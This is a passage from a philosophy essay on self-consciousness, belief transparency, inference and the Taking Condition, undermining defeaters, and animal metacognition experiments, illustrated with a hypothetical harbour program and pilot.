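Musholt agrees that perception carries the information Bermúdez describes, but denies that it represents the self. She treats the perceiver as an unarticulated constituent, like Z-land. Since we always see the world from our own position, we would waste effort by representing whose position it is. She distinguishes having a perspective from being aware that one has it, and thinks perception gives us only the perspective. Her earlier paper *Self-consciousness and nonconceptual content (2011)* makes the same distinction between implicit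 self-related information and explicit self-representation, and counts only the second as self-consciousness.

Musholt then uses the third mark against Bermúdez. A state can be immune to picking out the wrong person only if it picks out a person, and on her view the pilot's feeling doesn't. This explains why the *judgement* "My legs are crossed" is immune. The pilot forms it by applying her concept of herself to a feeling that doesn't represent anyone, so she could not have mistaken someone else for herself. If the feeling did represent the pilot, Musholt doesn't see what would stop it from misrepresenting her.

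That last step is weak, because some representations, such as the word "I", pick someone out but can't pick out the wrong person. In the discussion after her post, Musholt conceded that she wasn't sure she had a convincing argument that only her view can explain immunity.

Another commenter asked about people who feel somebody else's body "from the inside". If surgeons connected the pilot's nerves to another woman's legs, she might judge "My legs are crossed" and be wrong about whose legs they were. Musholt replies that this is irrelevant to beings whose nerves run to their own limbs. That seems fair, but the case also shows a limit of implicit information. The information is about the pilot only because of how her nerves run, just as the robot's reading was about the robot only because of its radio links, and a system with no symbol for itself can't represent the question of whether those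 connections are right.

The experience of moving is a harder case for Musholt. When a train pulls out beside yours, it can look as if either the other train or your own is moving, and the difference seems to be about who is moving. The philosopher John Schwenkler uses experiences of one's own motion to argue that vision represents the perceiver's position explicitly. Musholt answers that we might simply experience motion differently in the two cases. The survey launch, whose program has no entry for the launch itself, suggests how. A drifting buoy changes only one of the program's figures, while the launch's own movement changes them all, so the program can distinguish the two without representing the launch.

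So Musholt seems right that a point of view doesn't have to include its owner. However, another part of her account makes it harder to say that the gazelle has reasons. She understands nonconceptual content as a kind of know-how and, following Adrian Cussins, is inclined to judge it by standards of skill rather than truth. A gazelle that bolts at a rustle would then be acting well or badly, as a cyclist rides well or badly. But a reason for a belief is a reason to think that something is true, and a creature with only know-how might not have any beliefs for reasons to support. Musholt calls this part of her view a sketch. It also fits the example badly, because the gazelle can be wrong about whether the rustle comes from the bushes on the left.

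### A dilemma about concepts of oneself

De Sá Pereira defends the older view that self-consciousness requires a concept of oneself. He relies on Evans's Generality Constraint, which requires thinkers to be able to recombine their concepts. An infant who thinks that she is in pain has a concept of herself only if she can combine the same representation of herself with her other concepts and think, for example, that she is hungry or sleepy. She can do this without having the word "I" or thinking about her own thoughts.

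This leaves Bermúdez's supporters no room for nonconceptual self-consciousness. If there is good evidence that infants and animals knowingly represent themselves, De Sá Pereira counts these representations as primitive concepts. If the evidence is poor, it is better to suppose that they don't represent themselves at all. In that case, a gazelle perceives "a predator is coming towards *x*", which is true or false only relative to a subject, and the subject is whichever gazelle is perceiving.

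The choice may not be this stark. Imagine that the survey launch has an entry for its own hull. The launch can combine this entry with any position or heading, but not with "late" or "overheating", although it can apply both to other boats. The entry fails the Generality Constraint, but it still has the special connection to the rudder that made it natural to say that the launch represents its own body. It is unclear why something similar couldn't be true of an animal.

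Peacocke has argued for a middle level of this sort. One of his arguments is that a perception of a predator coming towards me is correct only if the predator is coming towards *me*, so I must be part of the perception's content. Perry's Z-landers show that this doesn't follow. Peacocke's other argument concerns a creature that sees a pond to its left and feels that it is moving straight ahead. The creature needs some way to register that the thing with the pond to its left is also the thing moving ahead. A person can infer this from "The pond is to my left" and "I am moving straight ahead", because both thoughts contain a concept of herself. Without such a concept, the creature seems to need some other representation of itself to connect the two.

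The quay robot combines information without representing itself. If the obstacle is two metres ahead and the robot is moving at half a metre per second, it divides the first number by the second and gets four seconds to stop. It doesn't have to establish that the thing near the obstacle is also the thing that is moving, because it has no readings for anything else. A system has to establish this only when it keeps such figures for several subjects, which is also the situation in which the shared map needed an entry for the robot.

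### Whether there is one point to see from

Gallagher (2025), in *Why a perceptual zero-point amounts to nothing*, argues that perception has no zero-point. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, used this term for the bodily "here" from which everything else is near or far, left or right. Peacocke once put the corresponding origin in the middle of the chest, and everyone discussed so far has spoken of a single place from which a creature perceives.

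He borrows Bermúdez's distinction between several frames of reference. When someone reaches for a cup, the relevant distance is from her hand. An American football player about to catch and kick a ball has to track its position relative to his eyes, his hands and one foot. He also has to track how his limbs lie relative to each other, and which way is up, which depends on gravity and not just on his body. Proprioception has no origin. One book can be closer to me than another, but it makes no sense to say that my hand is closer to me than my foot.

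Bertossa and colleagues (2008) seem to have found the zero-point through interviews, in which 83% of participants located the "I" that perceives in the head, midway behind the eyes. Gallagher objects that the interviewers first asked where things were in relation to "you" and then switched to "the I", as though it were an object that had to be somewhere. When one man answered that his "I" was his whole body, the interviewer asked him to explain. Alsmith and Longo had people adjust a pointer until it pointed at them. Most chose either the upper face or the upper torso, depending on which the pointer reached first.

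This makes it harder to claim that every perceiver represents itself as the point from which it perceives, because there may be no single point to represent. A robot with a camera on a mast and a gripper on an arm has to store the offset between the two, or it will miss what it reaches for. It thereby represents how two parts of its body are positioned relative to each other, but not that the parts are its own. Gallagher still allows for a subject who perceives, but he thinks we should describe the subject together with its surroundings and what it can do in them, which he calls the agentive situation.

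According to Simpson and Valente (2026), in *The philosophy of José Luis Bermúdez*, Bermúdez answers that Gallagher has asked the wrong question. He wants to know what it is like for experience to be *from* a zero-point, not whether we experience our bodies as a zero-point. But if the zero-point is only where experience is from, it needn't appear in the experience, which is roughly Musholt's view of the self. Serrahima (2026), in *Self-consciousness, ψ and φ*, questions whether Bermúdez's explanation of immunity to error fits with his view that there is something it is like to feel one's body as one's own. Simpson and Valente also report that Bermúdez now thinks his old account of how we ascribe bodily states to ourselves needs revising.

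### Looking outwards to find out what one believes

Most people can not only perceive from a point of view but also say "I believe that the channel is blocked". Neta's *The Puzzle of Transparency* quotes Evans's description of how they do this. If someone asks Evans whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he considers the same things he would if asked whether there *will* be one. He thinks about armies and treaties, not about himself. Philosophers call belief transparent because one can answer the question "Do I believe that *p*?" by doing whatever one does to answer the question whether *p*.

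People obviously do it this way, but it is puzzling that it works. Treaties are not evidence about Evans's mind, and he doesn't believe many truths. Richard Moran argues that we have the right to answer a question about ourselves by thinking about something else if we can assume that our reasons determine what we believe. The pilot weighs the reasons for thinking that the channel is blocked, and if she believes whatever she concludes from them, she can tell from her conclusion what she believes.

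Neta is sympathetic to this view but finds it incomplete. Drawing a conclusion is believing it, so the pilot can move from "I conclude that it's blocked" to "I believe that it's blocked" just by understanding the words, without Moran's assumption about reasons. And if we are entitled to assume that our reasons determine our beliefs, something about us must explain that entitlement and why it is stronger for some people and topics than for others.

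Alex Byrne thinks we make a strange but safe inference:

- The channel is blocked.
- Therefore, I believe that the channel is blocked.

The premise doesn't entail the conclusion or even make it more likely. But nobody can draw a conclusion from a premise without believing the premise, and in this case that belief makes the conclusion true, even if the premise is false. Neta accepts that this could give us knowledge, and objects mainly that it doesn't cover every case of transparency. Byrne defended his view against other critics in *Replies to Moran, Gallois, and Bar-On and Johnson* (2026).

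An engineer could easily give the harbour program this ability by adding a line of code that displays "I believe that the channel is blocked" whenever the estimate is above 0.9. The message would be as reliable as Byrne's inference, assuming that the estimate is a belief. But the program would display "The channel is blocked" in the same circumstances, and nothing it did would distinguish the two sentences. Evans saw this problem, and held that someone who can only follow the procedure doesn't yet fully understand "I believe that *p*", because she must also grasp that other people have beliefs.

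Musholt's account of how children learn to think about themselves also starts from other people. Perception and bodily feeling already give an infant information that concerns her, but she has to learn to represent it as being about her. Musholt thinks we can take a perspective on our own perspective because we are social beings, and she draws on developmental psychology to explain how. An infant who had only dealt with her own view would have no more use for the idea of a view than the Z-landers have for a name for Z-land. She begins to need that idea when she plays with people who see and want different things.

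Experiments by the psychologist John Flavell and his colleagues suggest that children come to this gradually. When a picture of a turtle lies flat on a table between a child and an adult, one of them sees it the right way up and the other sees it upside down. Three-year-olds usually know whether the adult can see a picture at all, but many of them can't say which way up the turtle looks to the adult. Most four-year-olds can. A child who understands this has to distinguish her own view of the turtle from the adult's. Similarly, when the quay robot began to share a map, it had to distinguish its location from another robot's, though not its view of the quay.

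It is less clear that she needs other people for this, since she could also compare how the turtle looks now with how it looked before she walked round the table. Either way, the child has spent years correcting her expectations about bears and blankets before she can think of those expectations as her own. On Musholt's account, the self-concept makes explicit the information that was already guiding her. Anyone who claims that she had no reasons during those years needs a separate argument that implicit information isn't enough for having them.

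### Saying why one believes it

Transparency also applies to reasons. If someone asks the pilot *why* she believes the channel is blocked, she will normally consider what indicates that it is blocked, and mention the ore carrier. Neta points out that this is just as puzzling, because the pilot is asked about the basis of her belief and answers with the carrier's position, which is a fact about the channel.

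Byrne's inference doesn't solve this version of the puzzle. The pilot can't safely move from "The carrier's position indicates that the channel is blocked" to "I believe that it's blocked because of the carrier's position". She might think that other evidence defeats this evidence, or that this evidence is too weak to settle the matter, and so have no belief either way. Requiring conclusive evidence wouldn't help, because people can usually say why they believe something even when their evidence is much weaker.

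Her answer can also be wrong in a way that "I believe it" can't. When someone questions the pilot who trusted her horoscope, she might look out of the window, see the carrier, and sincerely give it as her reason. The carrier is a good reason, but her belief rested on the horoscope. Her answer is correct only if her belief already rested on the carrier before anyone asked. Marcus would reply that a belief can't rest on anything unless its holder knows that she has the belief. But when Moran's thinker weighs her reasons, she is thinking about the channel, which she could do before she had learned to think of any view as her own.

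## Whether reasons require thoughts about one's own evidence

The pilot who trusted her horoscope is wrong when she says that the carrier is her reason for believing the channel is blocked, because her belief never rested on the carrier. Epistemologists call the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it *basing*. If basing involves thinking about what supports what, then a system without such thoughts has no operative reasons, however well it responds to its surroundings. Giving up beliefs raises a similar question. If the pilot sees a ship through binoculars and then learns that they are faulty, she should stop relying on what she saw. It seems that she can do this only by thinking about her evidence.

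### When one belief merely causes another

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, discusses someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, and concludes that the streets are wet. He is interested in conscious, voluntary reasoning, even when it takes no effort, and not in automatic processes such as turning towards a sudden noise.

One belief can cause another without anyone inferring anything. In an example that Boghossian borrows from Alvin Plantinga, a man sees someone he knows, drops his coffee, and comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief about who is there helps to cause his belief about the shirt, but he doesn't infer one from the other. Inference can be absent even when the causal route is direct. Boghossian also describes a habitual depressive who thinks "I am having so much fun" and immediately thinks that there is so much suffering in the world, without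 inferring the second thought from the first.

According to Boghossian, this is because the depressive doesn't take the cheerful thought to *support* the gloomy one. He develops a remark of Frege's into the Taking Condition, on which a thinker infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it and draws it because of this.

Hilary Kornblith thinks reasoning requires less than this, only that representations affect each other because of their content. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, replies that the depressive's thoughts also do this, yet they aren't reasoning. The difference can't be that rain supports the conclusion about the streets while fun doesn't support the thought about suffering, because people also reason badly, from premises that don't support their conclusions. The same objection may also apply to the harbour program. Its entry for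 the carrier raises the estimate because of what it represents, but this doesn't show that the program takes the carrier's position to support anything.

Boghossian has other arguments for the condition. We hold people responsible for how they reason, but not for the associations that come to mind or for how the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion look to them. He thinks this makes sense only if reasoning is something people *do*, and he sees no obvious way to explain that without the Taking Condition. He also points out that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms of arithmetic, but an ordinary person couldn't infer it directly from them because she can't take the axioms to support the theorem without going through the proof.

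These arguments are less decisive than the one about the depressive. We don't hold a fourteen-month-old responsible for believing that her bear is under the blanket, but that hardly shows that her belief has no basis. Sylvan's account of possessed reasons already handles the theorem example, since he denies that someone has the axioms as a reason if the proof is far beyond her abilities.

### The tortoise's regress

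The most obvious suggestion is that taking is a kind of belief. Boghossian rejects the version on which the pilot believes that her judgement about the carrier supports her judgement about the channel, because her reason is the carrier's position, not the fact that she has made a judgement about it. He also thinks this version requires too much of children. A boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle leaning against a tree. He thinks his friend wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so his friend must be behind the hedge. This looks like reasoning, though the boy may have no concept of a premise or of one belief justifying another.

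The belief might instead be a simple one about ships and channels. But this leads to a regress that Lewis Carroll described in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), a dialogue in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't draw the conclusion. Imagine a pilot who is like the tortoise. She believes two things:

- The carrier is lying across the channel.
- If the carrier is lying across the channel, the channel is blocked.

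She hasn't concluded that the channel is blocked, so we give her another belief, that if both of those things are true, then the channel is blocked. She accepts this, but now she has three beliefs and still no conclusion. If she needed an extra belief to get from two premises to the conclusion, she will need another to get there from three, and no number of added beliefs will be enough.

Adam Leite replies that the extra belief is a background condition, not a premise. Boghossian objects that a premise just is a belief on which the conclusion rests, so this reply relies on the notion we are trying to explain. Miracchi Titus and Carter, in *What the Tortoise Should Do*, ask what the belief does in the background. It might simply cause the pilot to draw the conclusion, in which case it is no better than the cheerful thought that triggers the depressive's gloom. Or the pilot might have to regard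 the belief as making her conclusion appropriate, and then we have to explain what it is to regard it that way.

Miracchi Titus and Carter raise the same problem for Ram Neta's view of what it is to base a belief on a reason. Neta holds that basing is the exercise of a disposition, and that this exercise includes a representation of itself as the thinker's own and as justifying her belief. If he is right, the harbour program can't base an estimate on anything, because it can't represent anything as its own. Miracchi Titus and Carter answer that the extra representation could be just one more cause. This shows that the representation isn't sufficient for basing, but it could still be necessary. However, if something else has to turn a mere cause into a reason, it is no longer obvious why basing would also need the representation.

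### Taking without believing

Perhaps taking the carrier's position to support a conclusion is only a disposition to draw that conclusion from it. Boghossian objects that this account doesn't exclude the depressive, who is also disposed to move from one thought to another. We want to say that the pilot is disposed to draw the conclusion *because* she takes it to follow, and a disposition can't explain itself.

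In *Rational belief, reflection, and undercutting defeat*, Hofmann cites a better proposal, by Errol Lord and Kurt Sylvan, which requires a more demanding disposition. On their proposal, a belief rests on a good reason if it is sustained by a competence to revise it should the reason stop being good enough. The pilot would change her mind if she learned that the channel had been widened and ships could now pass the carrier's stern. The depressive's gloomy thought doesn't depend in this way on how well anything supports it. As Hofmann points out, the proposal doesn't mention any belief about reasons. But it leaves out bad reasoning, since a belief that rests on a horoscope doesn't rest on a good reason, so it is better as an account of holding a belief for a good reason than of inference in general.

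Another proposal is that a person's reasons are the ones she would give if asked. Boghossian replies that her answer may be good evidence of what led her to her belief, but the fact that she would give it can't make it true. The pilot with the horoscope, for example, would sincerely mention the carrier, even though it isn't what led to the belief.

Boghossian also considers the idea that to infer is to follow a rule. Someone who follows the rule of answering every email at once treats the arrival of an email as a reason to answer it, so following a rule seems to involve taking something to be a reason. But to follow this rule, she has to know what it requires, notice that an email has come, and conclude that she must answer it. If following a rule always involves an inference, and every inference involves following a rule, nobody could begin to do either. According to Miracchi Titus and Carter,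 Boghossian ends up treating rule-following as something we can't analyse further. They object that this leaves basing as mysterious as it was.

Taking might also be an impression rather than a belief. It can seem to someone that there are more whole numbers than even numbers long after she has stopped being inclined to believe it. Boghossian calls such a state an intuition. Because an intuition isn't a belief, it won't become an extra premise. But in his earlier paper, he objected that an intuition couldn't explain why a thinker is justified in drawing her conclusion, since she would apparently have to infer from the intuition that the step is valid. In the later one, he says that an impression of support must drive every inference, and is inclined to think that an intuition must lie behind it. This fits the pilot, who sees at once what the carrier's position means. But we can still ask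 what makes her impression more than just another cause.

### Doing without the Taking Condition

Other philosophers would drop the Taking Condition. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that if the condition holds, automatic processes inside a person can't amount to inference, but concludes that we should give up the condition. In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies argues that the condition can't plausibly explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we get by inference, and that we can understand inference without it, though he doesn't claim that the condition is incoherent.

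Hlobil (2014), in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference*, explains why the Taking Condition seems plausible. It would be very odd to say, "It rained, so the streets are wet, but that's a bad inference." Hlobil compares this with Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it." The condition appears to explain what is wrong, because the speaker would be denying the support she had just relied on. Boghossian counts this in the condition's favour, while Hlobil thinks accounts of inference should be required to explain the oddity, but not to include the condition.

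In any case, the oddity arises only for someone who has an opinion about her inference. The harbour program can't judge that one of its steps is bad, so it can't contradict itself in this way. A thinker's opinions about her inferences shouldn't conflict with the inferences she makes, but it doesn't follow that she must have such opinions.

Miracchi Titus and Carter think that whether a belief is based on reasons depends on how it is formed, not on an additional state. They take basing a belief on reasons to be exercising a competence with proper respect for one's aim. They call basing "first-personal", but by their own argument this can't consist in adding a representation of oneself. They would ask whether the program is a cognitive agent at all, and giving it a variable that stands for itself would not settle that.

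Even if the Taking Condition is true, the pilot takes the carrier's position to support a conclusion about the channel, which isn't a thought about herself. Philip Pettit makes a similar demand when he says that a robot can't reason unless it can ask whether one proposition follows from another. Boghossian adds that a fully rational person must be able to check conclusions that simply come to her, by laying out how she reached them, and this requires her to think about her own reasoning. But he requires this only for full rationality, and he already counts the boy looking for his friend as a reasoner.

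### Evidence that a source is unreliable

A thinker may need thoughts about evidence to give up a belief even if she doesn't need them to form one. Melis and Monsó use a distinction between overriding and undermining defeaters that goes back to John Pollock's *Knowledge and Justification* (1974). Suppose a pilot looks through her binoculars and comes to believe that a channel is blocked. If she then sees a ferry sail straight through it, she has an overriding defeater, which is evidence that her belief is false. If she learns instead that her binoculars are faulty, she has an undermining defeater, which is a reason to stop believing that the channel is blocked but no reason to believe that it is clear.

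Melis and Monsó argue that to respond properly to learning that a source is unreliable, a subject must identify what comes from that source as evidence and judge it likely to mislead. They conclude that she must have thoughts about evidence, though not about her own thoughts. They distinguish this from merely losing interest in a source. An animal that repeatedly follows someone's directions and finds no food may give up out of frustration, without thinking that the directions are unreliable. Refusing to follow the same source when first meeting it in a new setting would be better evidence of such a thought.

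### One-level and two-level views

Hofmann calls the view that all rationality involves reflection the *one-level view*. By reflection he means having beliefs about whether one's own attitudes are as they should be, such as the belief that one of one's beliefs is unjustified. McDowell and Boyle hold this view, because they think that responding to a reason requires responding to it *as* a reason. On a *two-level view*, some rational responses to reasons involve reflection and others don't. Hofmann prefers the two-level view, but he constructs an argument for the other side:

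- Anyone who can respond to reasons can give up a belief in response to an undermining defeater.
- This takes the concept of belief, because an undermining defeater is evidence about how one formed or supported one's belief.
- Therefore, anyone who can respond to reasons has the concept of belief.

Hofmann rejects the first premise. A subject who couldn't form beliefs for reasons would have no rational beliefs to act on, whereas one who couldn't respond to undermining defeaters could still act rationally much of the time. The second subject could also give up beliefs that turned out to be false. Many simple beliefs also lapse without any new evidence. In Hofmann's example, Liz hears the doorbell while she is on the phone, and comes to believe that someone is *now* at the door. The sound is a reason to believe this only for a short time, so responding to it correctly includes dropping the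 belief a little later. Each of the program's estimates likewise lasts only until the next picture arrives.

Hofmann also doubts the second premise, though less firmly. A creature might simply be disposed to stop relying on a thermometer whenever a red light is on, but he finds it hard to see how an ordinary child could *learn* to do this without the concept of belief. Suppose a child uses a thermometer to tell whether things are too hot to touch, and her father tells her to ignore it when the red light is on. She might think the light means the thermometer is showing the opposite of the truth, and so treat an undermining defeater as an overriding one. To respond correctly, he thinks, she must understand that she should stop forming beliefs based on the thermometer.

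But she could instead learn that when the red light is on, the thermometer is just as likely to show "too hot" for a cold pan as for a hot one. All she needs to know is this fact about thermometers and pans.

### A broken camera

We can give the harbour program a fact of this kind. Suppose that it starts with a probability of 0.5 that the channel is blocked, and that an engineer has added a variable for whether a certain camera works. The camera works with probability 0.9. When it works, its report is right 95% of the time, and when it is broken, it reports "blocked" half the time, whatever is in the channel. The probability of a "blocked" report then depends on the channel as follows:

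- If the channel is blocked: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905
- If the channel is clear: 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095

The camera reports "blocked". Since the program began by treating both possibilities as equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives a new probability of 0.905 / (0.905 + 0.095) = 0.905, just enough to turn on the red light. Then a technician enters that the camera is broken. A broken camera is equally likely to report "blocked" in either case, so its report is no longer evidence for either. The estimate returns to 0.5, and the light goes off.

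A report of "clear" from a second, independent camera of the same kind would also have brought the estimate back to 0.5, by cancelling out the first report. But without the first camera's report, the second camera's "clear" would have lowered the estimate from 0.5 to 0.095, while news of the fault would have left it at 0.5. The program therefore doesn't make the child's mistake, because it treats the fault as a reason to ignore the report, not as a sign that the channel is clear.

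The program's variables stand for the channel, the reports and the cameras, and none refers to the program itself. (A camera may belong to the same machine as the program, but the program doesn't represent it as part of itself.) The program also has no concept of belief. So a system can respond to at least some undermining defeaters without representing itself or having a concept of belief. If "can respond" covers any system that reliably does so, the second premise of Hofmann's argument is false.

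The program may not even think about its evidence. It represents the camera as working or broken, much as it might represent a buoy as lit or unlit. No entry classes the report as evidence, and the report bears on the channel through the numbers that link them. If these numbers amount to a thought about evidence, then such thoughts are very easy to have. If they don't, then Melis and Monsó are wrong that discounting a source requires such thoughts. They would probably reply that the program doesn't think at all, but an animal's beliefs could be linked in a similar way.

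### A reply to Melis and Monsó

Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, accept that responding to undermining defeaters would show that animals can respond to reasons as reasons. They deny that existing experiments show animals doing this, because of what they call the Acquisition Problem. An animal usually finds out that a source is unreliable by following it and being misled. Each time a dog goes where someone points and finds an empty container, it gets an *overriding* defeater. After enough of these trials, it may simply associate that person with disappointment and ignore her without thinking that she is unreliable. So if an animal has learned about a source in this way, its behaviour doesn't favour either explanation.

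People can learn that a source is unreliable without being misled by it. If someone tells you that Amy's weather forecasts are usually wrong, or you see that everyone who knows her ignores them, you can discount her next forecast even if you have never relied on one. Niederl and Virányi suggest testing whether animals can learn about a source by watching how others treat it.

They think it is even more promising to study higher-order reasons in general, which are facts that affect whether other facts are reasons. Suppose an animal can reach food through either of two tunnels, one transparent and one opaque. The fact that a tunnel is opaque is a reason to choose it only when a competitor is watching. Experimenters would let the animal learn about the food, the tunnels and the competitor separately, then see which tunnel it chose the first time it met all three together.

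Such an experiment would rule out a learned association between these things, which would be an advance. But success might not show that the animal thinks about reasons. The harbour program responds correctly the first time it learns that a camera is broken, because its numbers already cover that combination of facts. Similarly, an animal might choose the opaque tunnel just because it expects the competitor won't see it there. This would be an impressive case of the holism Hurley describes, in which an agent's actions depend on many things together, but the animal's thoughts could all be about tunnels, food and competitors.

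Niederl and Virányi might not object, because they require little. Following Sylvan, they count a subject as recognising what a reason favours if it is competently attracted by the facts to the response they support. The animal in the tunnel could meet this condition, and perhaps the program could too. But then responding to a reason "as a reason" comes close to what Sylvan calls treating it like a reason, and Korsgaard and McDowell would not count this as reflection.

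### Forgetting where an estimate came from

Suppose that, instead of keeping the camera's report, the program deletes it to save space and stores only the resulting estimate, 0.905. An hour later, the technician records in the program that the camera has been broken since dawn. The program has no report to discount, and the state of a camera is not by itself evidence about the channel. The estimate stays at 0.905 and the light stays on. A ferry sailing through the channel could still lower the estimate, but the program can't remove what the broken camera contributed.

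People are often in this position. Someone who is sure that the last ferry leaves at eleven, but has forgotten where she read it, won't change her mind when she hears that the old timetable was full of mistakes. Boghossian holds that her belief still has the basis on which she formed it, unless she reconsiders it. He supports this with the example of a mathematician who can't keep every step of a long proof in mind. She relies on memory to preserve the earlier steps, but the steps themselves still justify her conclusion, not the fact that she remembers them. If he is right, someone can lose the ability to check a belief without losing her reason for it. But he thinks that memory preserves the original justification along with the belief, whereas the program has deleted the justification for its belief.

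To correct its estimate, the program needs some record of how the estimate arose. It could keep the camera's report and the starting probability of 0.5, and repeat the calculation when it learns of the fault. These are records of a camera and a channel, so the program doesn't have to represent its old estimate. But with a dozen cameras taking pictures all day, it would soon have a lot to store.

Attaching a note to each estimate would use fewer resources. The odds that the channel is blocked are the probability that it is blocked divided by the probability that it is clear. The camera's report raised these odds from 1 to about 9.5, so the note could record that the estimate came from that camera and that the report multiplied the odds by 9.5. When the program receives information about the fault, it divides the odds by 9.5, which returns them to 1. The note is about an estimate and not just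 about the harbour, and the program uses it to treat the estimate as something that can lose its support without any change in the channel. That makes the note a plausible case of a higher-order state.

The note records where *this estimate* came from, not that *I* made it, so it isn't yet a self-ascription. As long as the program stores only its own estimates, it doesn't need to record whose they are. This changes if it exchanges estimates with a program at the coastguard station. Suppose the coastguard's program sends the same estimate, 0.905. If the harbour program treats this as independent evidence, it multiplies 9.5 by 9.5, and its estimate rises to about 0.99. But if both estimates came from the same camera, it has counted one report twice. A note naming the camera would be enough to prevent this.

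The coastguard's program might also have no camera and only relay what it receives. Its message might identify the estimate's original source only as the computer in the north tower. To avoid counting its own estimate as fresh evidence, the harbour program has to recognise that *it* is the program on that computer. The quay robot faced the same problem when it had to find itself on a shared map. A record of where an estimate came from has to represent the program as itself only when the estimate could equally well have come from another source.

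### Doubts about one's own reasoning

The broken camera is what Hofmann calls a reasons-undercutting defeater, evidence that what one relies on isn't a good reason for one's belief. He distinguishes this from evidence that one hasn't properly based the belief on the reason. For example, a detective who learns that he is too tired to reason well has cause to doubt the conclusion he drew from his clues, even if the clues are as good as ever.

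The harbour program could get evidence of this kind from the port's equipment list, if the list says that the computer in the north tower is overheating and making mistakes in its arithmetic. This has no bearing on how strongly the camera's report supports the conclusion that the channel is blocked. Another computer with the same report should still arrive at 0.905. Only the program that runs on the overheating computer has a reason to distrust its own result, so it can't use the entry unless it knows that the entry is about itself. If it reads the entry without knowing this, it is like Perry following the trail of sugar. (An engineer could connect a heat sensor directly to a switch that turns off the light. The program would then respond correctly without a symbol for itself, but only to the fault for which the engineer had prepared it.)

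Thoughts about evidence and thoughts about oneself therefore serve different purposes. If a camera is faulty, anyone who has its report has a reason to discount it, and can do so without thinking about themselves. Evidence that a thinker's reasoning has gone wrong calls for only that thinker to change her mind, and she has to know, or have some built-in way of registering, that the evidence concerns her. A system that can do neither lacks an important safeguard against its own mistakes. To show that this leaves it with no reasons for any of its beliefs, a defender of the one-level view would have to explain why a belief can rest on good evidence only if its holder could also doubt how she had used that evidence.

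## What experiments with animals show

The pilot can tell us that she distrusts her binoculars, but experimenters have to infer from a chimpanzee's choices whether it thinks about its evidence at all. Those choices might show only that it is sensitive to evidence, meaning that its expectations change when the evidence does. They might also show that it has thoughts about evidence, for example that a certain window gives a misleading view, or thoughts about itself, for example that it has forgotten where the food is. The gazelle that runs from a rustle needs only sensitivity, and researchers disagree about whether any experiment demonstrates more than that.

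### Declining a test

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, gave two macaques a memory test. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick the same picture among others to earn a favourite food. On some trials, the monkey could skip the test after the wait and get a less attractive food instead. On others, it had to take the test. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* reports that after long waits the monkeys were less accurate and skipped more tests, but they still did well on the tests they chose to take.

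To see why this looks like knowing what one remembers, suppose that after a long wait a monkey still remembers the picture on 60 of 100 trials. On the other 40 it guesses among four pictures and gets 10 right. It scores 70% if it has to take every test, and would score about the same if it skipped tests at random. But if it skips only the tests where it has forgotten the picture, it gets all the rest right. So if a monkey does better on the tests it chooses, its choices must depend on something correlated with remembering. The length of the wait can't explain the difference if the wait is equally long on forced tests, and the difficulty of the test pictures can't explain it because the monkey chose before it saw them.

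Later experiments with macaques support this. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a 2024 review, monkeys also tend to decline a memory test when the experimenter hasn't shown them a picture to remember. In *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025), six monkeys judged their memories accurately both before and during a test.

Foote and Crystal (2007) adapted the design for rats in *Metacognition in the Rat*. As Crystal (2019) describes it, a rat heard a noise and had to classify it as short (2 to 3.62 seconds) or long (4.42 to 8 seconds). Before classifying it, the rat could sometimes decline the test for a small but guaranteed reward. Rats were more accurate when they chose to take the test than when they had to, and Foote and Crystal concluded that rats know when they don't know the answer.

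But a rat could get this result by attending only to the noise. Suppose a noise lasts 3.6 seconds, which counts as short, and the rat's sense of time is imprecise. Out of 100 such noises, 50 seem clearly short to it, 24 seem slightly short, 16 seem slightly long, and 10 seem clearly long. If the rat has to answer every time, it is right 74% of the time. Now suppose it has learned to opt out whenever a noise seems middling in length. This rule concerns how long noises last, not how much the rat knows about them, but a rat that follows it answers 60 times and is right 50 times, or 83%.

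Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in Animals*, later conceded that low-level mechanisms are enough to explain the data from existing methods. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, replied that learned associations explain some of the important results poorly. The macaques' behavior is harder to explain by association than the rats', because the macaques had no noise or picture in front of them to associate with skipping. Still, some ways of deciding involve neither associations nor thoughts about one's own mind.

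### Weak beliefs and feelings of knowing

In "Meta-cognition in Animals: A Skeptical Look" (2008), Peter Carruthers explains the monkeys' choices by the strength of their beliefs and desires. A monkey that clearly remembers a parrot has a strong belief that the picture showed a parrot, which makes it worth trying for the favourite food. If the belief is weak, the monkey's desire for the food it is certain to get is stronger, and the monkey chooses that food without having to believe that its belief is weak. Carruthers adds a mechanism that stops an animal from acting when two plans are almost equally attractive and makes it look for more information.

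The harbour program could work in the same way. An engineer might have it send a tug to check the channel when its estimate is between 0.3 and 0.7, and give a verdict otherwise. Its verdicts would then be right more often than if it always had to give one. But an estimate of 0.5 is still about the channel, and the program doesn't also estimate how good that estimate is.

A mechanism that checks the strength of plans before an animal carries them out doesn't give the animal a higher-order state, meaning one that represents the plans as plans. A thermostat that waits for a clear difference in temperature before it switches on also checks a signal before acting, but it doesn't represent the signal as a signal. Critics call the animal's mechanism second-order because it checks plans, which is a reasonable but broader use of the word.

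In *The Philosophy of Metacognition* (2013), Joëlle Proust defends a position between these two, on which animals monitor their own thinking without representing it *as* thinking. When someone tries to recall a name, they may feel that it is about to come, and this feeling depends on how the search is going. On Proust's view, a monkey can have a similar feeling and use it to decide whether to take a test, even if it has no concept of memory or belief. This differs from Carruthers's account because the feeling depends on the monkey's own mental activity, not just on how likely it is that the picture showed a parrot. If Proust is right, the feeling gives the monkey what Musholt calls implicit self-related information, without representing the monkey.

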